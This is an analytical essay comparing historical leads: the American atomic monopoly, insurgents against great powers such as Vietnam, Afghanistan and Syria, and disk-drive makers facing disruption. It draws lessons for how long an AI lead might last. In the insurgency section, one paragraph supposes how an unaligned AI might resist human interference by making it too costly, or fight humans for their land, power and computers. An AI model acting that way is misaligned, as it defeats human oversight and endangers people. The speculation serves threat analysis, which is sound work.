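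Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the Soviet bomb project a crash programme, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in one way or another, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

The Soviet Union was very worried about its uranium supply, and the Americans tried to limit it. American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to pass to Soviet control, but Soviet scientists found another 100 tons hidden in a German town, which saved them about a year on their first reactor. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. Uranium was much less scarce than he believed, and in 1946 the Soviets learned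 of very large deposits in their own zone of Germany.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, 20 months later than its government's target but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

### What the spies were worth

The best-known spy was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project as part of the British team. According to The New York Review of Books, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, had detailed information from Fuchs about the Los Alamos laboratory by the summer of 1945.

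Estimates of how much time this saved are close together:

- Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*.
- Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist on the project, put the saving from spying at "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017).
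- The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates of about two years for all the spies together.

Dean and Flerov's shared view is more credible because Dean had a motive to blame spies and Flerov had a motive to play down their role. Flerov added that Soviet workers still had to make the reactors, plutonium and explosives themselves. Holloway also thinks Soviet physicists could have built the bomb without any foreign intelligence, only more slowly.

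Without the spies, the monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. Even perfect secrecy could have gained the United States only roughly one or two more years, which is relevant to proposals to keep an AI lead through secrecy. Some of the information wasn't secret anyway. American scientists published a description of their methods, and the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb would work.

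### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations a plan to end the monopoly by agreement. An international agency would control uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology everywhere, and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The permanent members of the Security Council would give up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment for cheating.

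Stalin rejected the plan. The Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted in both the Security Council and the General Assembly, so without a veto Moscow would have had to trust a majority that usually sided with Washington. Moscow also suspected, according to Weapons and Warfare, that the plan would hold up the Soviet programme early on, while the Americans might find a way to avoid surrendering their own arsenal at the end.

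Baruch's plan was more generous than anything Britain offered its naval rivals, but it asked the Soviet Union, which was behind, to stop trying to catch up first and receive the benefits later. Stalin had also ordered his crash programme the year before, so better terms probably would not have persuaded him.

### Threats

Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb. He came closest in July 1948, when he sent B-29 bombers to Europe during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima, but the ones he sent lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic weapons.

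Hints of this kind may have made Stalin harder to deal with. He expected the Americans to use the bomb as leverage and adopted a policy he called "tenacity and steadfastness". At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, Soviet diplomats took a tougher line than the Americans had hoped. Holloway concludes that the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, because compromise might look like fear.

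### Preventive war

Preventive war meant attacking the Soviet Union before it could attack with atomic weapons of its own. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, long active in anti-war movements, and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued for launching or threatening a first strike. Gentile (2000) shows in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that the idea also had supporters in the armed forces.

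- In December 1947 the board that evaluated the bomb tests at Bikini proposed that the United States rethink what counts as aggression, so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff passed this on to Truman, marked the relevant paragraphs, and told him that the decision was a political one.
- In 1948 Admiral Ralph Ofstie, a member of that board, advocated a preventive atomic war in a classified memo.
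- In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace".
- Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview. The Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

The two public appeals came a year after the Soviet test ended the monopoly. Few people felt any urgency while it lasted, partly because they expected it to last longer.

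Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile attributes the failure of the idea of preventive war to the strong American belief that the country shouldn't strike first, and to uncertainty about whether a hostile ideology or a single bomb test would be enough to justify an attack.

Historians disagree about how common such thinking was. The strategist Bernard Brodie later recalled it as a live issue among "a very small but earnest minority". Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), on American strategy from 1949 to 1954, finds it surprisingly widespread. The title refers to a lead that loses value every year it goes unused. On Trachtenberg's account, officials adjusted their policy to the military balance. They avoided a showdown while they felt weak in 1950 and 1951, and became more willing to take risks once rearmament had made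 them stronger.

NSC 68, a government paper of April 1950, reflected the fear that the American atomic lead would not last. Its drafters, led by Paul Nitze, expected the Soviets to be capable of a surprise atomic attack on American territory by 1954 or 1955. They considered atomic superiority vital, according to *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (Wolk, 2000). They recommended spending more on a rapid build-up of forces to preserve the lead. The alternative, using the lead before it disappeared, survived in the Air Force until 1954. *Winged Defiance*, a Duke University thesis, follows this idea through to Project Control, a plan that stalled at the State Department that year.

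### Could the bombs have won a war?

Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives the size of the American stockpile:

| Year | Bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 |
| 1946 | 11 |
| 1947 | 32 |
| 1948 | 110 |
| 1949 | 235 |
| 1950 | 369 |

For the first two years of its monopoly, the United States had very few atomic bombs, and its own planners didn't know how few. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes a plan that assumed a large number of bombs when only nine existed and allowed for losing up to 35% of the bombers.

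In the 1949 Harmon Report, a military committee estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but wouldn't break the people's will, and might even strengthen it. The Soviet Union had already survived a loss on that scale after the German invasion.

The Joint Chiefs built this finding into Offtackle, a war plan they approved in December 1949. They expected the Soviet army to overrun western Europe whatever the bombers did. The Allies would hold Britain and North Africa, build up their forces and fight their way back, much as they had from 1942 to 1945. As far as the surviving evidence shows, Soviet planners expected the same kind of war. The forecast was never tested, but it was probably not just one side's wishful thinking, since two enemies with opposite interests both made it.

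A reader in Katja Grace's discussion of Bostrom's book proposed that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled a country that had recovered from the German invasion of 1941. The stockpile figures support the second reader's view, at least for 1945 to 1947. A government set on keeping its monopoly could have built bombs faster, but it would have had to start in 1945, when most Americans wanted their soldiers home.

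Stopping the Soviet bomb would have taken less than defeating the Soviet Union. Destroying a few reactors and laboratories might have delayed it for years, if the Americans had known where they were. But American intelligence misjudged the date of the first Soviet test by several years, so it probably didn't know enough to ensure that an attack would hit them all. The Soviet army could also still have marched west in reply.

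MacKenzie's *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion* describes a 1954 briefing on a plan to send 735 bombers against the Soviet Union at once, which would have left most of the country in ruins. By then the Soviets had about 150 bombs of their own, and Eisenhower rejected preventive war, citing "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else". The United States never had overwhelming force and a defenceless rival at the same time, so it's hard to tell how much of its restraint was moral.

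### Was four years unusual?

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists the years in which countries first had six strategic technologies, and estimates the gap between the leader and the nearest follower:

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission (atomic) bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 |
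| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 |

The 49-month figure for the atomic bomb matches the dates of the two tests, but the figure for the hydrogen bomb doesn't match the Soviet test listed in its row. By Holloway's dates, the Americans tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviets tested an intermediate type in August 1953 and a true one in November 1955. The gap is 36 months for a true hydrogen bomb and nine months for the listed test.

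Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical of such projects. The atomic monopoly was therefore long by the standards of its time, but short compared with China's monopoly on silk-making, which lasted more than two thousand years. These six cases were also all races between two superpowers that badly wanted the same technologies. Countries outside that rivalry took longer to follow the United States to the atomic bomb. Britain took seven years, France 15 and China 19.

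### A bigger arsenal with less and less use

The American lead in warheads lasted long after the monopoly ended. The figures below come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table published by CNDP, an Indian disarmament campaign.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 235 to 1 |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 74 to 1 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 15 to 1 |
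| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 13 to 1 |
| 1965 | 31,982 | 6,129 | 5 to 1 |

Official figures from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) are slightly lower for the 1960s, with a peak of 31,255 in 1967.

A lead of 15 to 1, which would be crushing in Lanchester's equations, gave the United States surprisingly little advantage because what mattered was how many Soviet bombs might get through. In 1954 Churchill wrote to Eisenhower that four or five of the latest hydrogen bombs would kill several million people in London. Once the weaker side could do that much damage, extra warheads on the stronger side added little. In October 1953 American officials had adopted a policy that relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation and, in the same document, predicted a stalemate.

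Eisenhower threatened to use nuclear weapons against China in 1955 and 1958, when it was shelling islands held by Taiwan, and both crises ended peacefully. Holloway doubts that the threats achieved much, since Mao seems to have wanted to make a political point rather than take the islands. Eisenhower also believed that nuclear threats had ended the Korean War, but Russian archives suggest that Stalin's death mattered more. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev used nuclear threats to try to force the West out of Berlin, and he failed.

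The United States could not prevent its allies from building the bomb. It stopped sharing nuclear work with Britain when the Second World War ended, but Britain had built its own bomb by 1952. France followed in 1960, mainly because it wanted a say in decisions about its own survival.

After that, the bomb spread more slowly. Of the ten countries in Bostrom's table, five had it by 1964, and the other five got it over the next four decades. Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* lists the ways Washington tried to hold others back, from arms control and permanent alliances to threats of coercion and even preventive war. Treaties, alliances and pressure probably account for most of the slowdown, although some countries may not have wanted a bomb. South Africa gave up its weapons in 1990 and then joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Kazakhstan, Belarus and Ukraine had dismantled theirs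 by 1996, according to USAFacts' *How many nuclear weapons does the US have*.

### The five case questions

The United States is the incumbent in both columns, and the Soviet Union is the challenger.

| Question | The monopoly, 1945–49 | The larger arsenal, 1949–65 |
|---|---|---|
| How big was the lead? | Total, but with only 6 bombs at first, and an economy four times as large | 235 warheads to 1 in 1949 |
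| What did the challenger bring? | Good physicists, spies and a crash programme | Hydrogen bombs, a few of which could destroy a great city |
| How fast could others copy it? | Four years, or perhaps five or six without spies | Nine months to three years for the hydrogen bomb |
| Did the incumbent have time to respond? | Yes, but it expected to have several years more | Yes, and it built thousands more warheads |
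| Did the lead grow, hold or shrink? | Gone in August 1949 | Shrank to 5 to 1, and lost most of its value as leverage well before that |

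## Insurgents against great powers

When American combat troops landed in Vietnam in 1965, the United States had about 32,000 nuclear warheads and North Vietnam had none. The Americans won most of the big battles but left in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975. Much of the war was an insurgency, a long violent struggle in which a non-state group tries to win power, independence or self-rule. Insurgents usually fight as guerrillas, in small bands that strike, avoid open battle and try to win over part of the population.

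### Vietnam, 1965–1975

In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and armed forces of about 2.5 million. North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 soldiers. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, the American force of about 500,000 in Vietnam was only a quarter of 1% of the US population.

North Vietnam also had powerful allies. The Soviet Union supplied anti-aircraft missiles, fighter planes and tanks. China supplied rifles and food, and between 1965 and 1969 it sent a total of about 320,000 soldiers, who repaired railways and manned anti-aircraft guns so that North Vietnamese troops could go south. The allies may have mattered even more as a deterrent. American leaders didn't invade the North, partly because they feared that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea.

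Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, divides the American war into four overlapping contests:

| Contest | American method | Opposing method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of the North, 1965–68 | Bombing to break the North's will | Fighters, radar and missiles | North Vietnam |
| Big battles in the South, 1965–69 | Attacks on regular units | Regular units that stood and fought | United States |
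| Guerrilla war, first method | Searches for guerrillas, backed by artillery and aircraft | Raids and ambushes | Guerrillas |
| Guerrilla war, second method | Forced resettlement of villagers, and killing of guerrilla leaders | Raids and ambushes | United States |

About 58,000 Americans died in the Vietnam War. In 1995 Vietnam's government estimated that 1.1 million communist fighters had died. American planners had assumed that the North would give up once its losses were high enough, but in 1967 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, concluded that inflicting such losses would amount to virtual genocide.

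In early 1968 communist forces attacked cities all over South Vietnam in the Tet offensive and suffered very heavy losses. Just before the offensive, the American commander, William Westmoreland, had declared that "the enemy's hopes are bankrupt". Americans then watched that enemy fighting in the middle of Saigon. The government refused the army's request for another 200,000 men, and President Lyndon Johnson decided not to run again.

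Arreguín-Toft's judgment that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969 is probably too strong, since the North launched a large conventional offensive in 1972. But he is surely right that its leaders expected American opinion to force a withdrawal and were prepared to wait. After guerrillas had helped to drive the Americans out in 1973, the North faced only South Vietnam, which was about its own size and was getting less and less American aid. The North's regular army took Saigon with tanks in April 1975.

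### Unequal stakes

In such a war, the great power has invaded the insurgents' country, and they can't invade it in return. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, thought this so obvious that people had ignored its consequences. The insurgents are fighting for survival and put the war before everything else, while in the great power it competes with schools, low taxes and the careers of rival politicians. Conscripts wonder why they should risk their lives, and the public starts to object to methods it would accept in a war for survival. Mack contrasts the lack of outrage in Britain at the bombing of Dresden with the American protests against napalm.

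The insurgents therefore have to stay in the field and keep adding to the war's burden on the enemy until the politicians who want to leave are stronger than those who want to stay. They don't have to destroy the enemy's army, and usually couldn't. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1969 that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000, and lost it in 1954 with nearly 200,000 men there. The defeat at Dien Bien Phu, which ended France's will to fight, involved only 3% of them.

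A great power can spread its troops out to hold territory, which lets guerrillas attack small groups of soldiers, or concentrate them, which leaves villages unguarded. Only a much bigger army can avoid both problems, and sending one increases the burden at home. This resembles the paradox of power, in which the richer side puts a smaller share of its resources into fighting because it has better uses for the rest.

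Mack also explains some great-power victories. The Soviet Union quickly crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Neither threatened to conquer it, but it saw both as barriers against another invasion from the west and feared that others would follow their example. Mack expected white settlers in Rhodesia and South Africa to be harder to beat than a much stronger colonial power, because they were fighting for their own position at home.

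He thought dictatorships might hold out longer than democracies because they can hide costs and silence critics. But he also thought quarrels inside the ruling group could still wear them down. Just after he finished the article, Portuguese officers tired of fighting in Africa overthrew their dictatorship, and by the end of 1975 Portugal had given up its African colonies.

Arreguín-Toft thinks Mack misread Vietnam. American leaders came to see the country as a test of their credibility everywhere, so they believed the stakes were high, and they limited the war mainly out of fear of China. He also points out that strong states won far more often in the nineteenth century, when the same imbalance of stakes should have applied. Mack's partial answer is that African and Asian armies then tended to meet Europeans in open battle, and lost before any public had time to tire of the war. If so, the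 challenger's method matters at least as much as the incumbent's stakes. Stakes are also hard to measure in advance, and analysts may infer that a country had little at stake simply because it left.

### Opposite strategies

Arreguín-Toft's own explanation concerns the strategies each side uses. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces to reduce its capacity to fight, while an indirect strategy attacks its will to fight. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare. The strong side's is barbarism, which he defines as the systematic violation of the laws of war, such as murdering prisoners or putting civilians in concentration camps.

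If both sides use the same kind of strategy, the stronger side should win quickly because nothing offsets its advantage. If they use opposite kinds, the war drags on, and the stronger side's public, having expected an easy victory, loses patience.

He tested this on wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had at least ten times the other's power, measured as population multiplied by armed forces. A country with only 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy meets that threshold. Strong sides won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, and weak sides won 63% of the wars in which they used opposite kinds. Wars lasted 2.7 years on average when the strategies matched and 4.9 years when they were opposite.

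The wins below come from his later book, as the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture* (2013) reports them. The last column comes from the 2001 article, which covers slightly fewer wars.

| Period | Wars | Won by the strong side | Wars with opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88% | 6% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 80% | 10% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65% | 16% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 49% | 22% |

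Both trends run the way he predicts, but the shift toward opposite strategies explains only a small part of the rise in weak sides' victories. Weak sides won 24% of the wars with matching strategies and 63% of those with opposite strategies. Opposite strategies became 16 percentage points more common between the first period and the last, which should have raised weak sides' share of victories by about 6 points. Their share actually rose by 39 points, from 12% to 51%.

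The coding also exaggerates the trend. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and ongoing wars as losses for the strong side, and the ongoing wars could only affect the most recent period. His weak winners include Japan, which was not an insurgent when it defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Only about 22 wars in two centuries had opposite strategies, so a few different judgments could change the result noticeably. Vietnam is one of the 22, although by his own account two of its four contests had matching strategies.

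### Armies that can't find the enemy

*Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) covers only insurgencies, to avoid mixing different kinds of war. Its data include 286 that ended between 1800 and 2005. In each, the rebels fought as guerrillas and there were at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 on each side. A government won if it destroyed the rebels or conceded nothing, drew if it met some of their demands, and lost if it met nearly all of them.

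Great powers won 81% of their wars against insurgents before the First World War and 40% after it. Other governments' win rate fell similarly, from 80% to 33%. In Europe after 1650, by contrast, the richer side began to win more often. Lyall and Wilson also found that a larger share of the world's military and industrial power improved a government's chances of winning before 1918 but had no clear effect in most of their tests for later years.

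One explanation for great powers' defeats by insurgents is that their armies mechanised. Until the First World War, soldiers mostly walked and bought or seized food from the people around them. This was often brutal, but it taught them who the local people were. Modern soldiers travel in vehicles, live on large bases and get their supplies from home, so they know much less about the villages they are supposed to control. They then punish the wrong people, which drives more villagers to support the rebels. In Vietnam, officials generally rated hamlets where marines on foot were constantly present as more reliable than hamlets protected by mechanised army units.

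The change around 1917 is weak evidence, because nationalism, mass literacy and much else spread in the same decades. The comparison within the later period is stronger evidence. From 1918 to 2005, moving from the least mechanised quarter of armies (more than 834 soldiers per vehicle) to the most mechanised (108 or fewer) cut a government's estimated chance of victory by about 50%, with a margin of error from 7% to 89%. For some of the paper's other estimates, the margin includes falls of more than 100%, which are impossible for a probability, so the paper is more convincing about the direction of these effects than about their size.

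Van Wie and Jacob Walden studied American and British units that rotated through Iraq after 2003 and concluded that it matters how an army uses its forces as well as how many vehicles it has. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, disputes the two main kinds of explanation, which focus on the government's army or on the rebels' weapons and motives, and traces the decline to colonial history.

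### What winning governments did

*Paths to Victory*, a 2013 study by the American research institute RAND, compares all 71 insurgencies that began and ended after the Second World War. Every government that won cut the rebels' supply of recruits, money and weapons, kept its own side committed, and adapted when the rebels changed their methods. No government that lost did all three. Governments that relied on force alone did worse than those that also dealt with the reasons people rebelled.

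These findings may be partly circular. Cutting off a rebel movement's recruits and weapons is nearly the same thing as beating it, and an army that wins will tend to look committed and adaptable afterwards.

A commenter on Small Wars Journal raised a different problem, that RAND counts some wars as government victories even though the colonial power left during or soon after them. In Malaya, Britain took twelve years to defeat a small, isolated and unpopular communist army, according to Army Times' *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021). But it had granted the country independence in 1957, before the fighting ended, handing power to a government it liked. Zhukov, who studied about 200 insurgencies, found that the apparent advantages of democracy and state power depend heavily on how one defines success.

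### Outside help, shelter and restraint

Researchers disagree about whether foreign support is decisive. Lyall and Wilson scored rebels on whether they received aid and whether they had a refuge in a neighbouring country. From 1918 on, governments that faced rebels with both had an estimated 87% lower chance of victory than those that faced rebels with neither. But the Dupuy Institute's *Third-Party Insurgencies* (2016), an analysis of 89 cases, found that outside support was not a primary cause of rebel success. One possible reason is that Lyall and Wilson count shelter as support. A refuge across a border that the enemy won't cross is harder for rebels to replace than weapons, which they can often capture or buy.

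Guerrillas need somewhere to hide, such as a forest, a mountain range, a friendly country or a crowd. Russia fought the Muslims of the Caucasus for 29 years. Its army made little headway until it cut down most of Chechnya's forests and could bring up heavy artillery. Resistance collapsed in 1859.

Insurgents also depend on their enemy's restraint, because they leave their farms and families under its control. In 1900 the Boers, Dutch-speaking settlers in South Africa, had lost one of their capitals to Britain, and their commanders were almost evenly divided over whether to continue. According to Arreguín-Toft, faith in British decency led them to choose guerrilla war. Britain put Boer civilians in camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and won the war.

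Cruelty can also backfire. In 1957 French troops destroyed the rebel network in the city of Algiers, partly through torture. News of the torture strengthened opposition to the war in France and resistance in Algeria, and France gave up the country within five years. A great power that answers to voters and wants to govern the population afterwards can't safely copy the Russian or British example, though an incumbent without those concerns might be able to.

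### Afghanistan and Syria

In 2020 the American economy was about a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's. The United States had driven the Taliban, an Islamist movement, from power in 2001, and at the peak of its deployment had about 100,000 soldiers in the country. The Taliban had shelter in Pakistan and could wait for the Americans to leave. In February 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw, in a deal with the Taliban that did not include the Afghan government. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, two weeks before the last American soldiers left.

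The Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, several times as many as the Taliban, but many units surrendered without a fight. They had relied on American aircraft and contractors, and once they expected to lose, each commander had good reason to negotiate a surrender early. The government's lead had therefore depended largely on American support. Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of dependence. In a review for the Irregular Warfare Initiative of studies from 2002 to 2022, only 4.1% of the variables studied concerned either relations between outside powers and the governments they help or military leadership and culture.

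Syria is a harder case for Mack, because the rebels were fighting their own government, which had nowhere to withdraw to. Bashar al-Assad's government held out for 13 years, with help from Iran, the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and, from 2015, the Russian air force. On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from the north-west, where Turkish troops had shielded them. They took Damascus on 8 December. Assad's protectors, unlike Assad, did not have their own survival at stake. Russia was busy in Ukraine, Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, and most of Assad's soldiers chose not to fight.

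Rebels have won nearly a quarter of civil wars since 1945, according to IGCC's *When Rebels Win* (2026), a podcast about the political scientist Kai Thaler's book of that name. That is about half the success rate of the weaker sides in Arreguín-Toft's data since 1950, though he counts stalemates as successes and includes wars between states. The difference fits Lyall and Wilson's finding that foreign occupiers did worse than home governments after 1918. They estimate that being an occupier cut a government's chance of victory by 59%.

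Other recent work makes these totals harder to interpret. Wedgwood Young and Florea (2025), in *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war*, argue that standard categories such as "victory" and "negotiated settlement" each cover very different outcomes. *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars* shows that revolutionary socialist rebels fought longer and deadlier wars than others but didn't win more often, because the threat they posed led governments to mobilise just as strongly. This suggests that a challenger that becomes more dangerous can also give the incumbent more reason to fight.

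### What the great powers kept

The losing great powers in Mack's cases gave up territory abroad but kept their resources at home. North Vietnam never threatened to occupy Washington, and the United States still had the world's largest economy when Saigon fell. The war in Algeria brought down France's Fourth Republic in 1958, and the African wars brought down Portugal's dictatorship, but in both countries the new rulers came from within.

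China is the main exception. In 1935 Mao Zedong's own army was down to about 8,000 men, and in 1949 his Communists took over a country of more than 500 million. They fought from inside the country, after Japan had spent eight years wearing down the government, and by the end they had large regular armies.

Vietnam-style success therefore depends on the incumbent being able to withdraw to safety. An unaligned AI that only wanted humans to leave it alone might win by making the losses from interfering outweigh the benefits. But one that wanted the incumbent's own land, power stations and computers would start a war in which the incumbent was fighting for survival and had every reason to use all of its resources.

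### The five case questions

The United States is the incumbent in the first two columns, and Assad's government and its allies are the incumbents in the third.

| Question | Vietnam, 1965–75 | Afghanistan, 2001–21 | Syria, 2011–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How big was the lead? | Ten times the people and ten times the soldiers | An economy about a thousand times as large | A national army and, from 2015, the Russian air force |
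| What did the challenger bring? | Guerrilla warfare, a regular army, and Soviet and Chinese aid | Guerrilla warfare, shelter in Pakistan and patience | A protected base and a well-timed attack |
| How fast could others copy it? | Copying was little use to a side that had territory to hold | The same | The same |
| Did the incumbent have time to respond? | Yes, but delay helped the challenger | Yes, twenty years | Yes, 13 years, but only days at the end |
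| Did the lead grow, hold or shrink? | Held at home, gone in Vietnam by 1975 | Held at home, gone in Afghanistan by August 2021 | Recovered after 2015, gone in December 2024 |

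## Market leaders and disruptive firms

France and the United States lost wars abroad but kept nearly everything they had at home. A company that loses its customers has no home territory to withdraw to, and small rivals have ruined some very large companies. Thousands of companies compete, so researchers can count the leaders that lasted as well as those that fell, which is much harder to do with empires.

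### Disk drives

The best-known theory of why leading companies fall began with the hard disk drive industry. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, explains why he chose it in the opening of his 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*, excerpted by ReadingGroupGuides. A friend had told him that disk drive companies were the nearest thing in business to fruit flies, which live and die so quickly that one researcher can study many generations.

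Between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, the disk drive industry moved from 14-inch disks to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches. In Christensen's account, each smaller drive was at first a worse product for existing customers. The first 8-inch drives held too little for makers of mainframes, the largest computers of the time, but makers of smaller machines called minicomputers accepted less storage to get a drive that fitted. The 8-inch drive then improved until it held enough for mainframes too. Later, makers of desktop computers were the first to buy 5.25-inch drives, and makers of portable computers were the first to buy 3.5-inch ones.

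Christensen argued that the established firms missed these changes because they were well managed. They listened to their best customers, who wanted more storage in the current size, and supplied it at a good profit. The smaller drives had a small market and thin margins, so a manager would have had trouble justifying moving engineers to them. By the time the old customers wanted the smaller drives, newcomers had years of practice making them.

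A disruptive innovation, in Christensen's sense, is a product that is worse by the usual standard but cheaper, simpler or more convenient. It sells first to buyers whom the market leaders neglect, then improves until it takes over the main market. Unlike the Aztecs, who could not copy Spanish steel and horses in time, the leaders could copy the innovation in time but choose not to.

The economist Mitsuru Igami compiled records of 178 drive makers over 23 years. His *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2013) reports that only about half of the established firms moved to the next drive size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. The others gradually disappeared as demand for the old size dried up. If a firm had an independent one-in-two chance of making each of the four changes of size, only about one firm in sixteen would have made them all.

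### Competing with oneself

An established firm gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because some of the new sales replace its own old ones, an effect economists call cannibalisation. Suppose new drives would earn any firm 6 units of profit but take 4 units away from an established firm's old drives. The newcomer would gain 6 and the established firm 2, so if starting production costs 3, only the newcomer will do it.

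Two other forces could matter as much. Size and bureaucracy might slow established firms by making it more expensive for them to switch. But established firms also have a reason to hurry, because moving early can discourage rivals from entering (preemption).

Igami set out to measure all three forces in the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives.

1. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would substitute one size for the other.
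2. He calculated how much profit a firm would make with any given number of rivals.
3. He worked out what costs of switching would best explain when firms had actually entered, left or adopted the new size.
4. He simulated the industry again with one force removed at a time.

To remove cannibalisation, for example, he split each established firm in two. One half made only old drives, and the other could start making new ones regardless of the effect on the first. The gap in the table is the difference between the percentages of newcomers and established firms that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the early years.

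| Simulation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All three forces present | 10.3 |
| No cannibalisation | 5.3 |
| No preemption | 16.5 |
| Equal switching costs for both groups | 51.7 |

Cannibalisation accounted for about half of the delay, and in the published version Igami (2017) raised the estimate to at least 57%. Preemption made established firms faster than they would otherwise have been. The most surprising result concerns costs. Switching cost an established firm less than half of what it cost a newcomer to enter, so the established firms weren't slow because switching was harder for them. (A newcomer could get most of its money back by selling up, though, so newcomers may still have been better at the innovation itself.)

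The drive industry is evidence against the idea that the larger side can simply copy the smaller side's strategy. The established drive makers could copy the newcomers, and do it more cheaply, but many waited to protect their old business and missed their chance. In Igami's model, an established firm's chance of switching in a given year peaked at 37% in the run-up to 1988, then dropped to 1% because a dozen firms were already making the new drives and another could hardly expect a profit.

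Firms that switched had good prospects. At the peak, seven established firms and ten newcomers made 3.5-inch drives. By 1998, four of the established firms and three of the newcomers were left, while every firm that had stayed with only the old size was gone.

### Christensen's cases under examination

The historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's theory in her New Yorker essay *The Disruption Machine* (Lepore, 2014). She re-examined his main examples, including disk drives, steel, department stores and mechanical excavators, and found facts that didn't fit. The drive maker Seagate, Christensen's model victim of disruption, was still a leading company in 2014 (Slate, 2014). Christensen replied angrily but agreed that people used the word "disruption" for almost anything. *Of waves and ripples*, by the consulting firm Deloitte, defended the theory and praised the way it had developed under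 questioning. It accused Lepore of trying to discredit the theory instead of correcting its flaws.

Christensen had long replied to unfavourable statistics by calling them too blunt, and said that careful study of many cases would bear him out. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh took him at his word. They listed all 77 cases in his first two books on the subject and questioned about 80 experts on the industries concerned, without mentioning disruption until the end of each conversation. They were looking for four things:

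| Element of the theory | Cases that had it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |

Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four, including Amazon and the accounting program QuickBooks. The local butchers who lost out to big meatpackers in the 1880s didn't fit, because they weren't steadily improving anything and had used much the same tools for decades. Less invasive methods had supposedly disrupted surgery, but one expert asked whether going beyond patients' needs would mean "too little risk of death".

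The 9% figure depends heavily on the strict second condition. Only 17 cases met it, so no more than 17 could have passed the whole test. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) points out that King and Baatartogtokh read the theory very literally. The last row is more useful for judging how long leads last. Incumbents lost a substantial part of their market in 62% of the cases, but Christensen had picked these cases as examples of incumbents losing, so the rate among all incumbents that face a promising new technology is probably lower.

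The theory also has a poor record of prediction. Christensen and a colleague warned drive makers that they were ignoring 1.8-inch drives just as they had ignored earlier sizes. A marketing executive at one of the firms publicly disagreed, and he was right. The industry stayed with 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives and stopped making 1.8-inch ones. In *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, King (2017) adds that Christensen played down the iPhone's prospects and later explained its success by saying it had disrupted personal computers, not other phones.

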